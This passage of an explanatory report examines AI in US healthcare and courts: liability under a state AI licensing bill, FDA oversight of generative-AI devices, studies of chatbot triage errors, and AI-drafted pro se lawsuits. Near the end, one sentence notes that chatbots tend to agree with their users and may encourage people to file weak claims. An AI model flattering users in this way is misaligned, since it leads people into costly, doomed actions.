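But the damages cap could greatly reduce his award. It applies to non-economic damages, such as compensation for suffering, while the company is in the trial period and substantially complies with the law. It does not protect a company that was grossly negligent or reckless. The bill leaves the amount of the cap to each state. If a court valued his lost wages and other financial losses at $100,000 and his suffering at $600,000, a $250,000 cap would cut his award from $700,000 to $350,000. Patients without jobs could lose a larger share because they have no lost wages to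 claim. But many states already cap such damages in claims against doctors, so he might have received no more if a doctor had made the mistake.

The same omission could harm other patients. Ten claims of $350,000 each would total $3.5 million, while the bill's example of suitable insurance pays at most $3 million in total. The bill's minimum surety bond, a further source of compensation, is only $50,000. The bill does tell companies to take the number of patients into account, but the director would have to enforce that requirement strictly.

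Bihorac objects that a board can question a doctor about a decision, whereas under the bill a company holds the licence and its software makes the decisions. But investigators could give the software the same patient's answers a thousand times and see how often it made the same mistake, which they could not do with a doctor. The bill requires companies to keep a copy of each version for two years for this purpose. However, it exempts parts that the company cannot access, such as another firm's large language model. If that model caused the mistake and its owner had since replaced it, investigators might be unable to reproduce the mistake.

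The director could suspend the company's licence, which would stop the same mistake across the state at once. The director might hesitate, though, because suspension would also cut off every patient who relied on the service. The company's medical director is a physician, but under the bill, holding that post does not create "per-se professional liability" for what the AI does. Bihorac reads this as a shield, although the wording seems to leave room for a claim over the physician's own conduct, such as approving an interview with no questions about mania.

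In its liability brief, which Muoio (2026) covers in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, the AMA instead assigns responsibility according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. The developer would be responsible if the AI's interview left out the vital question. The hospital would be responsible if it used the AI on young adults although the developer had tested it only on older ones. Doctors would be responsible only for clinical judgement they could meaningfully exercise.

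This gives each party a reason to prevent the errors it controls. But the patient must find out which party failed, and the people he might sue hold most of the records and can blame one another. The brief is a proposal, and courts and legislatures would decide whether to follow it.

If the law reserves the decision for a human, responsibility is easier to trace. In Illinois, a psychologist might use AI to summarise the man's history and miss the bipolar disorder because the summary left out an earlier manic episode. The psychologist would answer to the licensing board and in court. Whether that protects patients depends on how much time clinicians have to check the AI's work. A clinician who must approve 200 AI recommendations a day would need six hours and 40 minutes to spend two minutes on each. A rushed clinician might miss most of the errors and still take the blame for them.

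The ban would also do little for the man if he could not find a therapist and used a general chatbot at home instead. Illinois could fine a company that offered him therapy, but the fine would not compensate him. Cicero's argument for licensing is strongest for such patients, because they may use AI regardless of the law and would be better off if someone owed them a duty of care.

### Who benefits from each rule

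AI companies would gain a great deal from Cicero's bill. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act memo* (2026), written for an earlier version of the bill, promised "legal certainty for investors" and a way for start-ups to avoid waiting years for federal device clearance. The August version would also stop insurers from refusing to cover a service solely because a licensed AI provided it.

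Physicians have money at stake too. If a doctor must approve every AI decision, someone has to pay the doctor, which limits how far the AI can compete on price. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, AMA policy calls for clinical AI to work within a physician-led team. The AMA's liability brief would also limit doctors' responsibility for the AI's mistakes. Doctors would keep control and pass on some of the risk, although it is fair not to blame them for errors they could not have caught. Nurses have similar interests, and the California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979.

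A rule that benefits its supporters can also help patients. A licensing deadline could bring useful services to patients sooner and stop a hostile agency from delaying an application indefinitely. But a state could get most of that benefit, without letting unexamined AI treat anyone, by allowing the company to ask a court to order a decision. The damages cap is harder to justify as good for patients because, although it might attract more companies, patients injured by AI would bear the cost.

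The value of a doctor's review is easier to measure. In Utah, reviewing physicians wanted more information before approving some of the prescription renewals the AI recommended. Patients benefit if these extra checks prevent harm, but if outcomes would be the same without them, requiring review mainly protects doctors' work and makes care more expensive.

### One state's licence and the rest of the country

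One state's decision to license AI could spread to others. Under Cicero's bill, the director would license any company with an unrestricted authorisation for similar services in another state, usually without a new trial period. The director could refuse if, among other reasons, the other state's rules protected patients materially less. If many states passed the bill, companies would have good reason to apply first wherever approval was easiest. A national coalition is already preparing bills for the 2027 legislative sessions that would create regulatory sandboxes, according to *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*.

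Congress has yet to pass significant legislation on AI in healthcare, according to Holland & Knight (2026). *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, from Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, describes a proposal for a national system. A federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight would charge developers fees and certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard. A national office could collect evidence from far more patients than one state can, and companies could not seek out a lenient state. However, any mistake in the standard would affect the whole country.

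## Health chatbots and the US Food and Drug Administration

Companies that sell medical devices in a state must follow the FDA's rules as well as any state rules on licensing AI. By September 2026 the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, MedTech Dive reported. None used generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Yet about 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health advice, according to OpenAI figures in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. OpenAI can give that advice without the FDA's approval because a product's legal status depends mainly on what its maker says it is for.

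### What counts as a medical device

Under US law, a medical device is a product whose maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The FDA infers this intended use from labels, advertisements and other evidence of how the maker expects people to use the product. For example, a thermometer sold for checking fevers is a medical device, but one sold for roasting meat is not.

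The rules for a device depend on its risk. Companies can sell most of the simplest devices, such as bandages, without prior review. They usually have to show that a moderate-risk device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market, a route called 510(k) after a section of the law. If nothing similar exists, the company can ask the FDA to create a new category. The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, need their own evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials. The American Hospital Association says more than 96% of AI devices came through 510(k), according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*.

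In 2016 Congress excluded some software from the definition of a medical device, including products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. It also excluded some decision-support software, which gives recommendations to health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and the professional must be able to check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying on it. This second exclusion does not cover software that advises patients.

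Makers of chatbots for the public rely on intended use instead. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026, it said the product would support medical care and was not for diagnosis or treatment. A general chatbot is even further from the definition of a medical device, since its maker sells it for general tasks such as homework and recipes. But a user can describe chest pain to it and get an opinion on the cause. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that even low-risk software can come under FDA oversight if its claims or functions suggest clinical decision-making or time-critical use.

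### The January guidance and the August discussion paper

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents, one on decision support and one on wellness products. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did this without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the revisions would promote innovation in AI, although neither document specifically mentions AI.

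The decision-support guidance matters most for software that gives a clinician one answer. In the 2022 version, the FDA treated such software as a device because it reasoned that a list of options leaves the clinician more room for judgement. The agency will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). It will also apply less scrutiny to low-risk wellness products that take measurements such as blood pressure. On the same day, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

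Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's updated guidance changed. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) describes a more deregulatory approach, while Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* argues that the documents are not wholesale revisions. A company that sells diagnostic software to doctors may have gained a lot, but OpenAI gained little for ChatGPT, which was already outside the FDA's reach.

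In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, seeking opinions on 26 questions. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), many companies had expected draft guidance by then because the agency's advisers had met on the subject in November 2024 and November 2025. The paper proposes no policy. The FDA's web page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper also does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

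The FDA has moved faster with a pilot called TEMPO that lets companies collect data from real patients without first getting authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. An exemption from federal device rules does not by itself make such a service legal in a state such as Illinois, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals.

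### What the AMA wants

In October the AMA urged the FDA to base its oversight of generative AI on risk, to protect patients while supporting responsible innovation. In letters to Congress in April, it had argued that a product's regulatory status should depend on its function and not only on marketing claims. According to *AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care*, the letters said that simple disclaimers "should not be considered sufficient to escape regulatory review". The AMA also wanted chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and wanted Congress to stop them from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions without review.

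Current rules sort products into categories before sale, but a chatbot can move from casual conversation to therapeutic guidance in a single exchange, as the AMA told lawmakers in letters covered by Healthcare Dive. A rule based on function would catch this shift, but it would be hard to limit because a general chatbot can serve whatever function the user asks for. If the ability to answer a medical question made software a device, nearly every chatbot and many search engines would qualify. A narrower test could be based on how the software responds when someone describes symptoms. If it regularly names a likely diagnosis and advises whether to seek care, the FDA could treat it as a device regardless of its terms of service.

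Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals have also lobbied the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. They argue that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. Holding developers responsible would spare the groups' members work and perhaps lawsuits, but the argument is sound for the model itself, which a hospital can only test from outside. Hospitals, however, know more than developers about their own patients and how staff use a tool.

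Business groups worry that regulation will be too strict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It asks the FDA to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device from the framework, which would keep the gap the AMA wants to close. The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists.

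### Why device review fits chatbots badly

A typical older AI device might examine a photograph of the retina and report whether the patient has diabetic eye disease. The company can test it on thousands of photographs for which doctors know the answer, and the device on sale will behave like the one in the test. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that generative devices may accept open-ended questions, perform several tasks and give different answers to similar inputs. The FDA acknowledges in its paper that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large to test.

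By the same arithmetic as in Utah's prescription pilot, a company needs about 300 independent cases without a serious error to show, with 95% confidence, that its device's serious-error rate is below 1%. The maker of a retinal device can easily find 300 cases. A chatbot's maker would need 300,000 cases to show the same for each of 1,000 conditions. It would have to repeat the whole test for a new version of the model, unless it could show that the change made no difference. The FDA aims to decide 510(k) applications within 90 days of review time, and by then a newer model may be on sale.

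The FDA's paper suggests an approach to assessing AI devices "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). A device would first take benchmark tests of its medical knowledge and safety. The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, perhaps by running the device on real cases without letting anyone act on its answers, or by having actors play patients. The FDA would expect more evidence for devices that act more independently or whose errors could do more damage.

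This plan deals with the size of the problem by sampling, as a medical exam does, although a sample of answers reveals less about a model than about a doctor. Lenz (2026) raises a more practical difficulty in *Regulating a Moving Target*. A company normally decides what its device must do and derives the pass mark from that, but the FDA's paper does not explain how to write such requirements for a device whose answers vary.

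The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The people affected also disagree on who should do the monitoring. In an earlier consultation that drew more than 100 comments, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies opposed new requirements, according to Healthcare Dive. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the agency to end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

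### Approving changes in advance

In 2022, Congress partly addressed the problem of frequent updates by allowing companies to include a predetermined change control plan in their applications to the FDA. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, the tests each change must pass and the risks it could create. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

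For example, the maker of the retinal device might plan to support a new camera. It could promise to release the update only if the device still found at least 90% of the disease in a fixed set of photographs from that camera. If the update met that threshold, the company could release it the same day. Otherwise, the company would have to improve the update or drop it.

An advance plan for updates works best when a company knows what it will change. Updates must normally keep the device within its intended use, so a company could not use a plan for an asthma chatbot to make it advise on chest pain as well. Such a plan suits retraining a model on more data reasonably well, but not replacing it with a new model, because nobody can say in advance what the new one will do differently.

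Many companies also build on another company's model and may not know what the supplier has changed. The FDA has proposed letting suppliers file confidential information about their models with the agency. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compares this to how a gel capsule maker can give its recipe to the FDA without revealing it to the drug company that uses the capsule. But filing would be voluntary, and an AI company with hundreds of millions of other customers may see little reason to do it.

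Frequent updates also create a statistical problem. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing the planned test by luck. A company that tests ten such versions has about a 40% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Using fresh test cases for each version would not fix this. The FDA would need to see the failed tests too, or require companies that test often to pass by a wider margin.

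### What happens when people ask a chatbot

The best evidence on public use comes from an experiment at the University of Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios from a set of ten. Participants had to identify the underlying condition and choose what to do, such as stay at home or call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, or to a control group that could use any source. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

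| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information and that the models sometimes gave misleading replies. A relevant condition came up in about two thirds or more of all the conversations, which means many participants saw a correct answer but did not choose it. People with no medical training may find the right suggestion no more convincing than the wrong ones.

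This result bears directly on the FDA's proposed benchmarks. The models would have done very well on a test of naming the condition, but their scores would have been almost no guide to how their users fared. Newer models may do better, but they would have to do it by asking better questions and giving clearer advice, since the old ones already named about 95% of the conditions correctly. Only another trial with real people could measure that improvement.

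In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested a newer product on 60 cases written by clinicians, without real patients. They made 16 versions of each case, varying details such as the patient's race and gender, and compared the product's 960 answers with the level of urgency that three physicians had chosen. ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, it advised the patient to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions well.

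It also rated 65% of non-urgent cases as too urgent, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. (The study's abstract gives 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies. Some summaries report these as error rates, but they appear to be the shares it got right.) Playing down the symptoms in a case made the product much more likely to recommend less urgent care. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 11.7, which would raise a 10% chance of a less urgent recommendation to about 57%.

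The 52% is less precise than 960 answers might suggest, because the 16 versions of each case are not independent. If the cases were spread evenly over the four levels of urgency, only 15 were emergencies. The researchers also wrote the questions, whereas a worried user might add details or ask again, but the Oxford results give little reason to assume that real users would do better. The researchers tested the product soon after its launch in January, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

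The results look better when a clinician uses the AI. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that read their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant the clinician should look again before going on, but the clinician made every decision. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of about 5,700 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

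That is roughly one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits. It is less clear whether patients recovered better. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI helped run the study, so an independent replication would be valuable.

GPT-4o was among the models in both the Oxford experiment and the Kenyan study, so the quality of the model cannot explain the contrast. In Nairobi, a trained person had examined the patient and written the notes, and could recognise a bad suggestion. This somewhat supports treating software for professionals more leniently than software for patients, as Congress did in 2016. Under current practice, however, diagnostic software sold to hospitals may need FDA authorisation, while a chatbot that advises the public does not.

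### The FDA's staff and its own AI

If the FDA decided to review chatbots, it would need staff to do it. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed hundreds of recently hired FDA employees, including reviewers of medical devices, and within days asked many of them to return. The next month the Department of Health and Human Services announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 of its roughly 20,000 staff. The department said the cuts would not affect reviewers or inspectors, but they depend on colleagues who run computer systems, write policy and answer companies' questions. AI did not cause the cuts or any delays that result from them.

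The agency hopes that AI will help make up the difference. In June 2025 it gave staff Elsa, a chatbot that helps them review clinical trial protocols and choose facilities to inspect. According to RAPS, officials said that month that Elsa could not hallucinate, or invent facts, if staff used it on libraries of documents. Several employees soon said it often made up studies or misrepresented research, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's head of AI, conceded that such tools "could potentially hallucinate".

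An invented study is a particular problem for a reviewer, whose job is to check a company's evidence. A reviewer who must look up every reference loses much of the time Elsa saves. Elsa has changed a good deal since those reports, so the early complaints are weak evidence about the current version. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, version 4.0 arrived in May 2026 along with a new platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources.

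Evidence that Elsa speeds up reviews is thin too. Makary said that the first AI-assisted review took far less time than usual and that the reviewer "loved it", according to Law360's *FDA's AI Launch Raises Training and Accuracy Concerns*, but this is an anecdote about one review chosen by the agency's head. The law firm Morgan Lewis wrote in *FDA's AI-Assisted Review* (2025) that the effect on review times remained to be seen. A fair measurement would have to separate the tool's effect from that of staffing changes. If Elsa cut the time per review by 10%, the FDA could handle about 11% more applications with the same staff. Losing 10% of its reviewers would cancel that gain, so review times would stay the same even though the tool worked.

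### Bad advice or no advice

Whether a chatbot harms people depends on what they would do without it. Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms to ChatGPT Health and follow its advice, and that 20 of them have an emergency and 500 have nothing urgent. At the error rates in the triage test, about 10 of the 20 would wait too long, and 325 of the 500 would seek care sooner than they needed to. If 15 of the 20 would have gone to hospital at once without the chatbot, it has made things worse for about five people. If only five would have gone, it has helped about five.

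Members of the Oxford control group, who could search the web or use any other source, chose the right action about as often as people with a chatbot. The chatbots of 2024 therefore seem to have done little good or harm, on average, for people who had a search engine and a doctor to call. The experiment cannot show how chatbots affect people who have no doctor or cannot afford one. These people may gain more from sound advice, but advice alone cannot get them a blood test or a prescription.

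If chatbots send many people with minor complaints to emergency departments, patients with serious ones wait longer. The risks are different in mental health, where nearly a quarter of chatbot users in one survey said they had sought help. When patients in the triage test described suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health did not consistently direct them to crisis services. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that commercial chatbots are among the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

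Requiring approval before any chatbot could answer a health question would prevent some of this harm, but companies might make their chatbots refuse such questions, including the ones they answer well. The errors in the triage test suggest a narrower rule, which could require a company to test each new version on cases that physicians had classified as emergencies, publish the share it missed, and keep the old version in service if the new one did worse. The testing would take days rather than months, but the FDA would probably need new powers from Congress to impose the rule on products that are not legally devices.

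## Lawsuits and complaints written with AI

People also take legal problems to chatbots, which can write the document that starts a lawsuit. In the year to September 2025, about 41,500 new civil cases in US federal courts involved a self-represented (pro se) litigant, someone who brings or defends a lawsuit without a lawyer, compared with an average of about 23,200 a year from 2005 to 2022. Two studies connect the rise to AI, though neither proves that AI caused it, and a critic at Georgetown Law attributes it to hard times and politics instead. In the UK, a lawyer who prepares cases for professional regulators describes a similar rise in complaints against practitioners.

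### More people sue without a lawyer

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined about 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases with self-represented litigants stayed near 11% for almost two decades, then reached 14.5% in the fiscal year ending September 2024 and 16.8% the following year. In a second database, the share started nearer 14% and reached almost 20% in 2025, so both sources show a rise of nearly six percentage points.

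Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Filings by people with lawyers did not fall, which suggests that many of the new plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million filings and found that the share with self-represented plaintiffs rose from 11.33% to 16.94%. The second figure is not directly comparable with Shah and Levy's 16.8%, because it covers only self-represented plaintiffs and is an average for the whole period since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By the last quarter of fiscal 2025 the share was 22.3%. It had been rising by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and rose by about 3 points a year afterwards, with no clear jump at the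 release. This is roughly what one would expect if AI were responsible, because people take up new tools gradually.

Each case also produces more paperwork. Shah and Levy matched their cases to 46 million docket entries, which record what the parties file and the judge orders. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of cases per court must have risen by about 87% (2.58 ÷ 1.38 ≈ 1.87). Entries per case also rose by 23% when both sides had lawyers. An entry can be a one-line scheduling order or a long motion, so the count is only a rough measure of a judge's work.

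### Cases that have not finished

Recent cases can mislead a researcher because the slower ones haven't finished yet. Suppose half of all lawsuits take six months and half take 18, so the average is a year. Among cases filed nine months ago, only the six-month ones have finished, so a researcher who averages the finished cases will get six months and conclude that courts have become twice as fast.

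Shah and Levy avoid this by giving every case the same amount of time. Their data on outcomes end on 31 December 2025, so they keep only cases filed at least 180 days earlier and count only what happened in the first 180 days of each. The share of cases finished by day t is then

G(t) is the share of cases at least 180 days old that finished by day t, for t up to 180.

The method keeps unfinished cases in the denominator and ignores anything that happened after day 180, even in older cases. Its drawback is that it reveals nothing about slower cases. Shah and Levy repeated the analysis with windows of 90, 270 and 365 days and found much the same pattern.

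On this measure, self-represented cases finish about as fast as they did before the pandemic. Courts have so far absorbed the extra filings without longer waits, at least in cases that end early. As the queue example showed, a body with spare capacity can absorb extra work for some time. Judges may also be giving each case less attention.

### Why routine cases grew most

The National Center for State Courts' *GenAI Revolutionizing Court Filings* describes an Arkansas homeowner who paid a contractor $25,000 to remodel a bathroom, but he never did the work. She asks a chatbot for a petition and gets one she could file after minor changes. Most of the work in starting such a case is telling the story in the right format, but a patent case needs experts, months of evidence-gathering and a lawyer who can respond to the other side.

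Shah and Levy divided 86 types of case into "simple" and "complex" according to how often people had represented themselves before AI. The simple group includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, and the complex group includes patents, insurance and product liability. The share of self-represented cases rose sharply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex group. Federal courts publish standard complaint forms for the types that made up 63% of the simple cases, and for none of the complex ones.

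They explain the difference with a short model. Let V be what a lawyer is worth to a litigant, meaning the better result they can expect plus the effort they save, and let p be the lawyer's price. A person hires the lawyer if V is at least p. If AI makes self-help easier and lowers V by an amount a, the people who change their minds are those for whom V was between p and p + a. The self-represented share rises by

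F(p + a) − F(p),

where F(x) is the share of litigants to whom a lawyer is worth less than x. In a consumer dispute, a lawyer might be worth $5,500 and cost $5,000, so a $1,000 benefit from AI changes the decision. In a patent case the lawyer may be worth far more than the fee, and the same $1,000 changes nothing. AI can also bring in people who would never have sued. A claim with an expected value of $800 is not worth $1,500 of someone's time, but it is worth $300.

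The grouping has a weakness as evidence, however, because it picks out the cases in which people already went without lawyers. Anything that pushed more people to do so, including poverty, would probably show up there first. The amount of paperwork in each case is stronger evidence. Entries per self-represented case rose by 48% in the simple group and hardly at all in the complex one. Poverty could bring more people to court, but it is less obvious why it would make each of them file more.

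### How many complaints contain AI text

To look for AI more directly, Shah and Levy sampled 200 federal complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the 2026 share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 24%.

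Shah and Levy's sample includes complaints written by lawyers, which several readers have missed. *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, an alert to businesses from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, presents the 18% as a share of self-represented complaints. Self-represented complaints are under-represented in the sample because it comes from a public archive that depends on uploads by its users, who are mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, the share among their complaints is higher than 18%, but the study cannot show how much higher.

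Cohen-Sasson studied only complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, 12,842 in all, from civil rights cases and a broad category called "other statutory" cases. The measure of AI use combines three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words common in chatbot output, and a varied vocabulary. Because some people already wrote this way, Cohen-Sasson subtracted the rate among complaints filed before ChatGPT's release. The remainder was 13.9% of complaints written freely and 4.3% of those on a court's standard form, which leaves less room for AI text. This method misses people who used a chatbot for research or advice but wrote the complaint themselves.

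### The Georgetown critique

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy claim more than their data can support. It offers two other explanations for the rise, questions the detector, and objects to how Shah and Levy describe people without lawyers.

The first alternative explanation is economic hardship. By the end of 2025 US households owed $18.8 trillion, more people were falling behind on credit cards and car loans, and people who cannot pay a debt often cannot pay a lawyer. But people in debt are usually the ones being sued, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Hardship could still affect plaintiffs, such as people who lose a job and cannot afford a lawyer to challenge the dismissal. Cohen-Sasson has some evidence on this from fee waivers, which plaintiffs can request if they cannot afford the $405 filing fee. The share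 of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. If those rates apply to all the filings in the study, about three quarters of the additional plaintiffs paid the fee, though some of them may have been struggling without being poor enough for a waiver.

The Georgetown author also notes that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, but that rise started from a pandemic low. In Shah and Levy's case-level data, the self-represented share was 14.1% in 2019, 12.5% in 2021 and 14.1% again in 2022, so the early rise only returned the share to its 2019 level.

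Past recessions are better evidence for the hardship explanation. By the Georgetown author's count, self-represented filings rose 42% from 2008 to 2012. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports a rise of nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. Whichever figure is right, filings can rise without AI, but the recent increase is much larger, at 79% above the earlier average.

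The second explanation is that the federal government stopped protecting people, so they had to sue for themselves. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost an estimated 70% of its lawyers. But the timing fits only part of the rise. Filings had already reached 31,478 in fiscal 2024, before the new administration took office in January 2025. That was 45% of the way from the old average to the 2025 figure. The cuts could explain some of the remaining 55%, which neither study rules out. Immigration policy may also add to filings. Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge there expects the court's civil caseload to double this year because of petitions from immigrants in detention and AI-assisted suits.

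The critique is right that Pangram's published benchmark did not include legal text and that detectors have wrongly flagged people writing in a second language. But the detector flagged only one of Shah and Levy's 800 older legal complaints, and a steady rate of false alarms could not produce a rise from 1% to 18%. If the detector missed some AI text, the true figure is higher.

Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The researchers recalibrated detectors using filings that cited court cases invented by AI, so they could be confident AI had been used. After recalibration, the share of the county's complaints showing signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. That figure leaves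 out debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), which reports a similar share for San Francisco. The exact percentages remain uncertain, but two methods applied to different courts both found a steep rise.

None of this shows that AI caused the lawsuits. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that nobody has established whether AI is "driving litigation that otherwise would not have come to court". Someone who would have sued anyway may have used a chatbot to write the complaint. Shah and Levy say in their introduction that they "do not claim to identify a causal effect", because everyone got access to the chatbots at once and they had no unaffected group for comparison. Yet their conclusion calls the increase "technology-driven", which is inconsistent with that disclaimer.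 AI is the most likely main cause, because the rise is so large, widespread and concentrated in paperwork, but its share of the increase is unknown.

The last objection is that the paper blames the poor by calling their cases a burden. Extra cases take judges' time whoever files them, and saying so does not imply that the plaintiffs did anything wrong. The critique's stronger point is that others are adding to the work too. Self-represented litigants account for 59% of the roughly 31,200 cases a year above the old average, and people and companies with lawyers account for the rest. In state courts, which handle most US civil cases, a few companies file debt collection suits in bulk and often win because the debtor never responds. AI could also make those suits cheaper.

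### Whether more lawsuits bring more justice

People without lawyers rarely won before AI. Self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017, according to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Shah and Levy found little change in how cases end, counting only those that finished within 180 days:

| Outcome | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
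| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Settlement | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The Georgetown author takes the fall in losses and the rise in settlements as signs of improvement. But dismissals also rose, so the combined share of losses and dismissals fell only from 79% to 76%. Cases that reach trial usually take longer than 180 days, and the table leaves them out.

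More people get something when more people sue, even if each person's odds stay the same. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to over 2,500. There were two to three additional dismissals for each additional settlement. The records do not include settlement amounts, and a defendant may pay a small sum to end a weak claim that would cost more to fight.

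Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI did worse. Judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of other freely written complaints, even though the AI-flagged ones cited more law. Among cases that ended in a judgment for one side, plaintiffs won 6.4% of those with AI-flagged complaints and 8.4% of the others, but only 47 flagged cases ended this way, so the difference could easily be chance. (The win rates in the table are lower because they also count cases without such a judgment.) The gap in dismissals may also be exaggerated because Cohen-Sasson compared only finished cases. AI-flagged complaints are newer on average, and the newer cases that have already finished are disproportionately those that ended quickly, often by dismissal.

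One explanation is that federal judges look for specific facts that make a claim plausible, while chatbots more readily supply citations. Another is that people with weak claims used to give up when they tried to write the complaint or when a lawyer turned them down. A chatbot can write the complaint for them and, since chatbots tend to agree with their users, may also encourage them to file it. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer, told Law360 Pulse about a woman who filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, apparently with AI. The court struck most of them and then threw out the case. He thought a lawyer could have won her some money.

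Nan Zhong approached some 80 lawyers and organisations about suing four universities that had rejected his son, and none took the case. He and his son sued anyway, using AI, and have partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits.

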